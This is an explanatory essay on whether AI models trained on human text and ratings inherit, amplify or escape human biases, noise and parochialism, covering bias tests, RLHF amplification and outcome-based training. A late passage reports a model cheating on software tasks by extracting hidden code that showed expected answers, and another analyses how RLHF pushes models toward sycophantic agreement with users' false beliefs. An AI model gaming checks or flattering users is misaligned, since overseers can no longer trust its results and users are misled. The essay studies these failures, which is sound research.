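# Whether AI judgment trained on human data escapes human biases and parochialism

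## The claim, the terms and how human data enter a language model

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system that learns to predict text from very large amounts of it. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. People ask these systems for facts and also for judgments, such as which applicant to interview, how likely an event is, or whether a patient needs another test. One argument for accepting these judgments, or even letting them replace human ones, is that a machine might avoid the failings of human judges. People misread probabilities, favour their own group, and take the outlook of their own place and time for common sense.

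The reply is that an AI learns from human writing and human ratings, so it may have the same cognitive limits as people. A law that reserves a decision for human officials keeps those limits in the decision, but a law that gives the decision to an AI may keep them too.

Lawyers had a version of this dispute about simpler algorithms. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022) argued that algorithms eliminate random variation between decision-makers and can counteract cognitive biases, because they rely on statistical predictors where people use mental shortcuts. He also granted that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination through its inputs or through the outcome it is built to predict. Research on bail decisions supports his case for algorithms. Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023) describes work by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm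 outperformed judges. The strictest judges are not strict only with the riskiest defendants. If they were, they could prevent as much crime as they do now while jailing only 48.2 percent as many people. The post attributes part of the judges' poorer performance to "Current Offense Bias", the tendency to give too much weight to the current charge.

This result does not carry straight over to language models, because the bail algorithm learned from what defendants later did, whereas a language model learns first from what people wrote. Reproducing people's mental shortcuts helps a model predict their writing. Whether the model ends up doing better than people has to be tested by comparing the two. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, point out that public officials have to ask whether the digital procedure works better than the human one, not whether it is perfect.

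### Bias, noise and parochialism

Suppose five officials read the same asylum application and each scores how well the evidence supports the claim, from 0 to 100. A full investigation would have supported a score of 60. The officials give 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, so their average is 40, which is 20 points too low. If their scores are also too low across many other applications, they have a *bias*, meaning that their judgments depart from a stated standard in the same direction across cases. The spread of their scores around 40 is *noise*, or scatter with no common direction in judgments of the same case.

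The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explains in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. In the example, bias contributes 20 squared, or 400. Noise contributes 200, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean of 40. The sum, 600, is the average squared distance of the scores from the right answer. Kahneman suspects that noise is often the larger part and that organisations rarely notice it. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent when pricing the same case, but they differed by about 55 percent.

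Real asylum decisions vary widely between judges. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), from a nonpartisan American data project, reports that over six years one judge in San Francisco granted asylum in 4.8 percent of cases and another in 97.1 percent. The gap is not a clean measure of noise, because the judges heard different cases and the gap between a court's extremes tends to be wider when it has many judges. Even so, in an analysis of such gaps, TRAC concludes that the legitimacy of the claims cannot explain them and points to the judges' predilections. A judge's consistent leaning is a bias in that judge, but it also creates noise in the court, because the outcome of a case depends on which judge hears it.

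*Parochialism* means treating the outlook of one culture, group or period as if it held for everyone. Imagine that all five officials think an honest witness tells her story in order and with dates. An applicant from a place where people date events by harvests and births will then score low with every one of them. Swapping one official for another changes nothing. Nor will a noise audit help, the exercise Kahneman recommends, in which an organisation gives interchangeable employees the same case and looks at the spread of their answers. The audit needs no correct answer, which is usually its great convenience, but here it would find five people in agreement and raise no alarm. (When Nesterak asked how noise differs between countries and cultures, Kahneman replied that he had no answer yet.)

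A single model that assessed every application in a country would remove the differences between officials, but it would also apply any bias it had to every applicant. Not all variation is a defect. Kahneman defines noise as *unwanted* variability, and he does not want film reviewers to be identical. Where officials differ because reasonable people differ, uniform answers remove variation worth keeping. A language model's answers may not even be uniform, since they can change with the wording of the question or the order of the options.

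### The standard behind a bias

In *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks this is too broad. A basketball referee who always calls a certain foul on the wrong player, equally often for both teams, departs from the rules systematically, but most people would call him incompetent rather than biased. That seems right for the everyday word, which is an accusation of favouritism. Researchers who test language models mostly use the statistical sense, in which the referee is biased, so a high bias score need not mean that a model is prejudiced against anyone.

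To call a judgment biased in either sense, one must say what it departs from. Sometimes the standard is logic. A treatment with a 90 percent survival rate has a 10 percent mortality rate, so anyone who accepts it under one description and refuses it under the other has made an error, whichever choice is better. *CogBias* (2026), a test of language models, uses only tasks whose answers can be computed from Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating a probability on new evidence), the rules of valid inference, or expected frequencies.

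With bail, the standard is whether the released defendant later committed a crime. Equal treatment is a different standard. It requires similar decisions in relevantly similar cases, and the difficulty is deciding which similarities are relevant. One can check for equal treatment without knowing the right decision, for instance by changing only the applicant's nationality in a file and seeing whether the decision changes.

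Sometimes people disagree about the standard itself. According to TRAC, American immigration courts granted asylum to 38.2 percent of applicants in August 2024 and to 19.2 percent in August 2025. Whether the courts were too generous in the first year, too harsh in the second, or neither depends partly on whether the applications had changed. It also depends on how one weighs sending a persecuted person home against admitting someone without a valid claim, and no calculation can settle that. An AI that reproduced either year's decisions would be favoring one side of that disagreement.

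### Where human judgment enters a model

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) think it likely that human biases "creep into" language models through human-created text, human-defined instructions and human feedback, but they do not test this. Biases can also enter by other routes, and the routes differ in whose judgment they bring into the model. A model that drafts the asylum office's assessments may help illustrate these differences.

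*Pretraining* is the first stage, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. For the asylum model, that text would include court rulings, news reports, memoirs and angry comment threads. Training rewards accurate prediction whether or not the argument in the text is sound. Parochialism can enter here because some languages, countries and decades have left far more digital text than others.

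*Fine-tuning* is later training that turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In one form, developers show the model example answers to sample instructions. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) observe that people wrote many of these answers, which often involve reasoning and decisions, so the writers' habits could pass into the model. In their experiments, however, pretraining played the larger role. If the person who wrote the sample assessments distrusted stories without dates, the asylum model could copy that pattern.

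Developers also pay *raters* to compare or score model answers. They use these ratings to train a *reward model*, which predicts the answer a rater would prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF passes on the raters' preferences, whatever the reasons for them. For example, a rater with two minutes and no knowledge of the applicant's country may well pick the assessment that sounds more confident.

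Developers also write rules for their models. Anthropic publishes a constitution and OpenAI a Model Spec, and both companies use these documents in training. A rule about when to give people the benefit of the doubt would settle a contested value for every office that used the model. A bias can therefore move from the human decision-maker to the choices of those who made or instructed the AI, a shift referred to here as *relocation*.

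*Outcome-based training* rewards an answer for passing a check rather than for pleasing anyone. This largely avoids these problems in arithmetic, but somebody still has to choose the check, so Sunstein's warning about what an algorithm's makers have it predict applies here. If the asylum model is rewarded for matching past decisions, it learns to predict what judges decide, including the effects of their predilections. If it is rewarded for predicting what later happened to applicants, the developer needs to know what happened to people whom the courts sent home, and will have records for only some of them. Bail data have the same gap, since nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

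The last way human data enter a model is through the *prompt*, the text that the user or the deploying organisation gives it. An official who writes "confirm that this claim is weak" has already supplied a judgment. Differences between prompts can affect bias even when they aren't meant to steer the model. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases and collected more than 2.8 million answers. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases, by up to 14.9 percent, but worsened one, which they call overattribution, by up to 8.8 percent. A measured bias therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

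### How a bias test works

The usual method comes from experimental psychology. The researcher writes two versions of a question that differ only in an element that should not matter, and compares the answers. One bias tested this way is *anchoring*, in which a number that someone has just seen pulls their next estimate toward it. In an example from Itzhak and colleagues, the model plays a quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company who must decide how much testing equipment to devote to a new protocol. The question in the control version is "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?" In the treatment version, another question comes first, "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" Both versions offer the same options, from 0 to 100 percent.

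There is no right allocation, and the test requires only that the 74 make no difference. Malberg and colleagues use software to generate the number, so it carries no information. The model has no way to detect this, however, so one could object that from its position the number might be a hint, as it would be if a manager's boss had asked.

In its simple form their score is

score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

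where a₁ is the answer to the control version, a₂ the answer to the treatment version, and k is either 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction psychologists expect from people. If the model answers 40 percent without the anchor and 60 percent with it, the difference is 20, the larger answer is 60, and the score is 0.33. The same answers the other way round give −0.33, and identical answers give 0. The score always lies between −1 and 1. Because of the division, though, it does not measure the size of the shift alone: a move from 10 to 30 scores 0.67, and a move from 70 to 90 scores 0.22.

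One pair of answers proves little, so Malberg and colleagues averaged over many. They tested for 30 biases in 200 management scenarios with five variants each, which gave 30,000 pairs. The 20 models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, averaged about 0.4 on anchoring. A program that picked options at random averaged 0.00, as expected, because its positive and negative shifts cancel out. But its average absolute score over all the tests was 0.54, higher than any language model's, and this came from noise alone, not bias. Low scores can also be misleading. The smallest model ranked among the least biased, but it failed to choose an option in a third of the tests.

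Other designs also use pairs but build or score them differently. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) names a target option that a biased person would favour, then calculates the share of treatment answers that choose it minus the share of control answers that do. *CogBias* includes pairs that reverse the order of the information, and pairs in which one version omits the fact that would settle the question, so the model may rely on a stereotype instead.

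### Four possible results, and the choice of human baseline

A positive score shows that a model has a bias, but comparing the model with people requires giving people the same test. Suppose people's anchoring score is 0.3. If the model also scores about 0.3, it has *inherited* the bias, at least in the sense that the two scores match; finding out whether human data caused the match requires a different experiment. If the model scores 0.6, it has *amplified* the bias, and if it scores 0.1, the bias is *reduced*. The human bias may also be gone, *replaced* by one that humans lack. In tests by Malberg and colleagues, models on average strongly favoured change in situations where people are known to stick with the status quo, which may be a case of replacement. However, the study compared the models with the random program and the psychological literature, not with people who took the same test.

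The *human baseline* is the group of people researchers compare a model with. It may consist of lay volunteers, professionals or a panel, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. If volunteers score 0.5 on anchoring and experienced managers score 0.2, a model that scores 0.3 reduces bias relative to the volunteers but amplifies it relative to the managers.

Whether a model is more accurate than human judges can also depend on whether the humans decide alone or as a panel. Suppose a model always gives the asylum application a score of 38. Its bias is 22 points, slightly worse than the five officials' 20, but its squared error is 484, against an average of 600 for the officials, because its scores don't vary. An applicant who would otherwise face one official at random therefore does better, on average, with the more biased model. If the five officials instead confer and report their average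 of 40, their squared error falls to 400, below the model's, because averaging removes their noise, though their bias is still 20 points.

So a claim to have beaten "humans" means little unless we know which humans were tested and under what conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people were in the baseline, what qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them, and any important differences between the human test and the AI test. These requirements make sense for bias tests too. For a decision about whether to hand a task to an AI, the natural baseline is the people who would otherwise do it, with their usual time and colleagues.

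Even that baseline can fail to reveal parochialism. If the officials and the model both expect an honest witness to give dates, the comparison will show no difference between them. Finding the problem requires judges who do not share that expectation.

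## What theory predicts about learning from biased humans

A model that learns from people does not have to repeat any particular person's mistakes. Which mistakes it repeats depends on how similar people's errors are.

### Averaging removes noise and leaves shared bias

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100, and people's answers average 110 with a standard deviation of 20. Their bias is then 10 and their noise is 20, so the mean squared error of a single person's answer is 10² + 20² = 500. If we average the independent answers of 25 people, the noise part falls from 400 to 400/25 = 16, but the bias part stays at 100, so the total is 116. With 2,500 people, the total is 100.16. Adding more people can't bring the error below 100, because averaging doesn't remove the bias they share.

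Individual leanings cancel out in the average. If one official is always 15 points stricter than her colleagues and another is always 15 points more lenient, their average shows neither habit. The 10 points in the example are what remains after individual leanings have cancelled out.

The error of a perfect imitator of these people depends on what it imitates. If it reproduces the full range of human answers in their true proportions, its error is 500, the same as that of a person picked at random. If it always gives the human average of 110, its error is 100, a fifth as large, but it is still exactly as biased as the people it imitates.

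People's errors can also coincide on a single question without leaning the same way on every question. Imagine that everyone reads the same newspaper, and that it sometimes prints a figure that is too high and sometimes one that is too low. Over many questions its readers have no bias, yet averaging their answers to any one question will not remove the error, because they all read the same figure. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on how groups of fallible problem-solvers can reach reliable answers, gives the variance of a group's vote when its members share influences of this kind. The same formula holds for averages of estimates:

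variance = σ²/n + ((n − 1)/n) · γσ²

Here n is the number of people, σ is the standard deviation of one person's answers, and γ is the correlation between any two people's errors. With σ = 20, n = 25 and γ = 0.3, the variance is 131, compared with 16 if the errors were uncorrelated. As the crowd grows, the variance falls toward 120, so the total error in the example cannot fall below 220.

Majority votes have a similar floor on their error rate. Suppose each voter has a 75 percent chance of being right on four questions out of five, but only a 30 percent chance on the fifth, which contains a trap. A single voter is right 66 percent of the time overall. A very large group is right 80 percent of the time, because it gets every ordinary question right and every trap question wrong. *Odds Law* proves that, in general, a growing group's error rate approaches the share of questions on which shared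 circumstances push its members' chance of being right below 50 percent. If that never happens, the group still reaches the truth, though correlated errors slow it down.

A language model has learned from so many people that the size of the group hardly limits its accuracy. Its accuracy depends mainly on how many of the questions people ask it are trap questions. Consulting several models may not help, since models can also share errors.

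### How an imitator can outperform the people it learned from

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, then picks one according to a setting called *temperature*. At temperature 1, the model picks each continuation as often as its probability indicates. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable one, so it works like a majority vote among the people who wrote the training data.

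*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when such a vote lets a model outperform everyone it learned from. It defines transcendence as scoring better, on average over a set of test questions, than the best single expert in the model's data. The paper proves that this can't happen at temperature 1 in an idealised setting where every expert answers the same kinds of question equally often, because the model's score is then the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score. At low temperatures transcendence is possible, provided that always giving the most common answer beats the best expert.

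A hypothetical asylum office shows how that condition can arise. Five officials each know one country well, and the office receives equal numbers of claims from all five countries. Each question about a country has four possible answers. An official always answers correctly about her own country and guesses at random about the others, so she is right 40 percent of the time. On any given question, the right option gets 40 percent of the answers, half from the expert and half from lucky guesses, while each wrong option gets 20 percent. A model that gives the most common answer is right every time.

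If the four officials who don't know the country share a misconception instead of guessing, the right answer gets 20 percent of the votes and the misconception gets 80 percent. The same model is then wrong every time. It does worse than any of the officials, because each of them still gets her own country right.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small language models on transcripts of games from the website Lichess, without giving them the board or the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. At a temperature close to 0, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at about 1500, well above anyone in their data. They surpassed those players only at low temperatures. Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by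 about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits a plausible account of weak chess, in which players do reasonably well until they blunder, and different players blunder in different places.

The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data lacked diversity. They measured how much players' moves varied in common positions and found less variation in the games up to 1500 than in the weaker sets. Their hypothesis is that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. If that is right, most players at 1500 miss the same things, and a vote among them will not find what they miss. The result shows a model removing errors, and they say it offers no evidence that a model could devise solutions beyond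 a human expert's reach.

Non-experts often share misconceptions, as some of the same researchers acknowledge in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), so a vote can't be relied on. To study this harder case, they invented a world of people, places and occupations, simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained language models on paragraphs the experts produced. When the experts' errors were independent, voting worked well. With 100 experts who each had only 20 percent of the facts right, a model at temperature 0 answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly.

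For shared misconceptions they propose a different remedy, which depends on who writes about what. In their simulation an expert includes a fact in a paragraph with probability

p = αs + (1 − α)

where s is the share of that topic the expert has right and α measures how far experts keep to what they know. With enough experts and a high α, the models came close to perfect accuracy, even when each expert had only 1 or 10 percent of the facts right. In the asylum office, this would mean that the one official who knows a country writes, say, eight assessments of it for every one that each colleague writes. The right answer then appears in eight texts out of twelve, and the misconception is in the minority.

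The condition is demanding, though. At the lowest α in the experiment, 0.8, an expert includes a fact from a topic she knows nothing about only a fifth as often as a fact from a topic she has mastered. People who write on the internet probably show less restraint than this, especially about immigration or medicine, where people who know little write a lot.

A model can also combine facts when no single person knows them all. If one expert knows only where a woman was born, and another knows only who founded that town, neither can name the founder of her birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model on separate facts, plus examples that combined facts known to the same expert. It then correctly answered 34 percent of the questions that required combining facts from different experts, compared with a baseline of 20 percent. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, its accuracy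 rose above 60 percent.

So training on human text does not by itself limit a model to human performance. But in all these experiments, either the result of a game or the record of the invented world settled who was right. Where voting helped, people made different errors but agreed on the correct answers.

### How training can enlarge a shared error

If 60 percent of people answer a two-choice question incorrectly, a model that matches human frequencies will be wrong 60 percent of the time, but a model that always gives the most common answer will be wrong every time. The same procedure that improved the chess models amplifies human error in this case.

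Training on human ratings can have a similar effect. In an idealised form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use for their analysis, reinforcement learning from human feedback changes a model as follows:

π_new(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is a possible answer, and π_base(y|x) and π_new(y|x) are the probabilities that the model gives that answer before and after the training. The reward model's score for the answer is r(x, y), and β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores. The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is the best solution when the developer wants high rewards but also penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. A larger β makes the penalty lighter.

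Reward models commonly derive the scores in this formula from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If 60 percent of rater choices favour a biased answer over a sound one, the biased answer's score must be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose the base model also gives the biased answer 60 percent of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. At β = 1, training multiplies these odds by 1.5, and the biased answer's share rises to about 69 percent. At β = 5, training multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times, which raises them to 11.4 to 1, a share of about 92 percent.

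In this example, training amplified the raters' modest bias by counting it repeatedly, though the raters became no more biased. Raising β here has exactly the same effect as lowering the temperature. β = 1 gives the same shares as a temperature of 1/2, and β = 5 gives the same shares as a temperature of 1/6.

Raters can also reduce a bias. If 60 percent of their choices favour the sound answer, the biased answer's share falls from 60 percent to 50 percent at β = 1 and to about 16 percent at β = 5. Whether this kind of training increases or reduces a bias therefore depends on whether raters choose the biased answer more or less than half the time.

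When there are many possible answers, training can favor a kind of answer that scores poorly on average if a few answers of that kind score very high. Suppose a user has stated a false belief. Every answer that corrects the belief scores 0. Of the answers that agree with it, nine in ten are clumsy and score −1, and one in ten is charming and scores 2. The base model agrees half the time. Because agreement scores worse on average, weak training reduces it, to 45 percent at β = 0.5. At β = 2 the charming answers dominate and the model agrees 85 percent of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that stronger training can reverse the direction of the change in general. They also show that training barely changes a model that was already nearly certain of its answer.

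To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions in which the user also stated a wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. They then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, which is another way of pushing toward high reward. As they chose from more answers, the rate of agreement rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, which were the majority.

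Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer answers that agree with a falsehood because agreement seems more supportive, or because the raters hold the same false belief. They conjecture that if shared belief is the main cause, the problem should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Raters may not be the only source of a reward model's leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found value differences that go back to the pretrained model.

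All these figures describe an idealized case. Developers train reward models on limited data and stop training before it reaches the solution in the formula. A given β also means little unless the scale of the scores is known. Still, the example shows that amplification can occur without malice or unusual data.

Majority views are also amplified when nobody is in error. Suppose 60 percent of people think an asylum office should give a doubtful applicant the benefit of the doubt, and 40 percent disagree. A model that started with this split and learned from raters who were split the same way would take the majority view 92 percent of the time at β = 5. Unlike a factual question, this one may have no correct answer, in which case the model would be mostly leaving out a reasonable minority opinion rather than an error.

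### Separating what people value from their mistakes

An AI might avoid people's mistakes by working out what they are trying to achieve and pursuing that. In one version of this approach, inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers someone's goals from their actions. Such programs usually assume that people choose the best action, apart from random mistakes. But anchoring and similar biases aren't random, so a program that makes this assumption will treat a repeated mistake as something the person wanted.

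Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the difficulty goes deeper than a bad assumption. They describe a person by two components. One is a reward function R, which represents what she values. The other is a planner p, which turns values into actions and contains all her rationality and all her biases. Her behaviour in every situation, her policy π, is the planner's output when applied to her values:

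π = p(R)

An observer sees only a person's behavior, π. Many pairs of a planning process p and a reward function R produce the same π, much as many pairs of numbers add up to ten.

An official might refuse a claim for protection that, on the evidence, is 60 percent likely to be true. She may want to protect anyone who is probably in danger but have underestimated the probability. Or she may have judged it correctly and care a great deal about keeping out false claims. An AI meant to do what she would do without her errors should grant the claim in the first case and refuse it in the second. It can't learn which case applies by watching her refuse a thousand more such claims.

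Behaviour places no limit on values, and the proof takes one line. For any reward function, one can define a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation that fits, does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By that measure, one of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour is that she values nothing and simply acts this way. Another is that she is perfectly rational and values exactly whatever she does at each moment. And for any sensible account of her, there is an opposite one, about equally simple, in which she wants the reverse of everything and is systematically wrong about how to get it.

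The claim that the sensible account is *more* complex than the silly ones rests on informal arguments and is presented as a conjecture. The results also hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, a term with no agreed definition.

One objection is that people infer each other's values from imperfect behaviour every day. We watch a friend miss a train and conclude that she was late, not that she dislikes trains. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and infer that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. For example, one could assume that people err in certain known ways, such as giving too little weight to the future, and correct for this when estimating their values. Or one could assume that a person's considered view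 of her own choice is a better guide to her values than the choice itself. Some such assumption is needed even when a mistake is plain. If a patient chooses differently when told a treatment's survival rate than when told the matching death rate, we can conclude from logic alone that one of the choices was a mistake, but not which one.

Language models seem to have more evidence than the observer in the theorem, because human text is full of people regretting decisions, excusing them and arguing over whether they were foolish. The theorem still applies, because writing an apology is itself behaviour and someone has to assume that the apology was sincere. But a model that learns the ordinary conventions for reading apologies might separate values from errors about as well as people do.

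It might also do so no better than people, and with the same blind spots. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and evidence that basic intuitions about rationality vary between cultures. An AI that "corrects" human errors therefore has to adopt someone's view of what an error is. If it adopts the view most common in its training text, the step meant to remove human limitations will reintroduce parochialism.

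### Training on outcomes instead of opinions

Outcome-based training is the main way to get past imitation. The formula for training on ratings still applies, but the reward now comes from checking the answer. If the right answer scores 1 and the wrong answer 0, then on the earlier question, which the base model gets wrong 60 percent of the time, the wrong answer's share falls to about 36 percent at β = 1 and about 1 percent at β = 5. This works no matter how many humans share the error, provided the model sometimes gives the right answer, because an answer with zero probability stays at zero however large the reward.

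The chess models trained to imitate human players levelled off at a rating of about 1500. But AlphaZero, a program that learned from the results of games against itself, beat the strongest existing chess engines by a wide margin.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City bail records to predict whether a released defendant would fail to appear in court, the only risk that state law told judges to consider. No one could observe whether jailed defendants would have appeared, so the researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until the overall jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. In a simulation, using the algorithm's rankings could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without changing the number of people jailed, or reduce jailing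 by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime.

In a less discussed experiment from the same study, the researchers trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions and found that it outperformed the judges. They interpret this to mean that whatever made a judge depart from the usual pattern in a particular case, such as a mood or the defendant's appearance, added more noise than information. This illustrates the argument from averaging with decisions from a real court. But the model still reproduces the bias that the judges share, and identifying that bias requires data on outcomes.

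Outcome-based training has two limits. One is that the outcome chosen for training may not match the truth. In the arithmetic example, if the check records 110 whenever the truth is 100, a model that learns perfectly from the check will answer 110.

The best-known real case is a commercial algorithm that helped American hospitals decide which patients should get extra care, studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019). Its makers wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, and had it predict the cost of their care, since sick people usually cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so an algorithm that predicted costs well rated Black patients as less needy than they were. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.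 The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

No rater had to prefer white patients for the algorithm to favor them. Spending was unequal, and choosing cost as the outcome to predict carried that inequality into the algorithm's scores. Better training would not have helped, because more accurate predictions of cost would still have reflected the unequal spending.

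The other limit is that a model may learn to pass the check without doing the task. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI models, saw this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR reports its results as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. If it discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these measurements robust.

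This was a test of a finished model, and METR did not study how the model learned to cheat. The same weakness would matter in training, however, since a check that accepts both solutions and exploits rewards both. It is sobering that the cheating occurred in software, one of the fields where checking is easiest. Shapira and colleagues say that if a reward favours wrong answers where an objective check is available, the fault lies in how the check was specified. That is true, but the developer still has to specify it properly. Exploiting a test's hidden files isn't a human cognitive bias in the usual sense, so a model of this kind may lose the biases of its teachers and acquire a failing that they did not have.

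### What to expect from the evidence

If this theory is right, models should escape human limitations most where answers can be checked and people's errors differ, as in arithmetic, chess and many factual questions. Forecasting fits in part, because events eventually settle the answer, but people may all be wrong about an event for the same reason. Models should escape least where people share an error and disagree about what counts as a right answer, as in decisions about asylum, punishment or what one generation owes another.

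Many cases lie between these extremes. On many probability puzzles, for example, most people make the same mistake, but the answers can be checked. On such questions, a model that only imitates people should do no better than they do and may do worse, while outcome-based training should help a great deal.

The theory also suggests separating two kinds of test that researchers often report together. A *belief task* has a correct answer, such as a probability. A *preference task* asks for a choice that depends on what one values, such as whether to accept a gamble. Training against correct answers should reduce errors on belief tasks. The same reasoning doesn't apply to preference tasks, because it is often unclear which choice would be a mistake.

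It would count against this account if models regularly overcame widely shared human errors without any check, correction or instruction that pointed them the right way. So would finding that models still make the ordinary human errors on belief tasks after extensive training on correct answers to the same kind of question.

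## Experiments on beliefs, probabilities and choices under risk

Economists have given belief tasks and preference tasks to the same language models and compared the results. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models sixteen questions, ten about beliefs and six about preferences. Psychologists and economists had written the questions over several decades to expose errors in people.

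The researchers tested a large advanced model, a smaller version and an older one from each of four companies. These were GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI; Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 2 from Anthropic; Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1.5 Flash and 1.0 Pro from Google; and Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B from Meta. All twelve date from 2022 to 2024 and predate reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Each model answered each question 100 times.

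### Two choices that contradict each other

Suppose someone gives you $1,000, and you must then choose between a 50 percent chance of winning another $1,000 and a sure gain of $500. Most people take the sure $500. Now suppose you receive $2,000 instead, and must choose between a 50 percent chance of losing $1,000 and a sure loss of $500. Most people choose the gamble.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky published this pair of problems in 1979. Both problems offer the same final outcomes. The sure option leaves you $1,500 richer than when you started, and the gamble leaves you either $1,000 or $2,000 richer, with equal probability.

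Expected utility theory, the usual standard of rational choice in economics, assigns a value u, called utility, to each amount of wealth a person might end up with. It then weights each value by its probability. If you started with wealth w, preferring the sure option in the first problem means that

u(w + 1,500) > ½u(w + 1,000) + ½u(w + 2,000)

Preferring the gamble in the second problem implies the reverse inequality, so no utility function can satisfy both preferences. People switch because they treat the gift as already theirs, which makes the first problem seem to be about gains and the second about losses. Kahneman and Tversky built *Prospect theory* on patterns like this one. It describes people as judging outcomes relative to a reference point and feeling losses more strongly than equal gains.

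Bini and colleagues put both problems in one prompt and told each model to treat them as completely separate. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the contradictory pair of answers typical of people in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B chose the sure option in both problems every time.

The researchers sorted answers into "rational", "human-like" (irrational in the way most people are) and "other". For this pair, they counted answers as rational only if they chose the sure option in both problems. Answers outside the "rational" category can still be consistent. Someone who gambles both times is as consistent as someone who takes the sure option both times, but her answers would fall under "other".

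### Better beliefs and more human preferences

Newer and larger models did much better on the belief questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each did so on eight, and Llama 3 70B on five.

The preference questions showed the opposite pattern. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. The table shows the percentage of the four large models' answers that matched the usual human answer.

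| Preference question | What people tend to do | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses | Take a sure gain but gamble to avoid a sure loss | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Loss aversion | Refuse a favourable gamble because it includes a loss | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Probability weighting | Give small probabilities too much weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
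| Narrow framing | Judge each choice in isolation | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ambiguity aversion | Prefer known odds to unknown odds | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Grow less patient as a reward gets close | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

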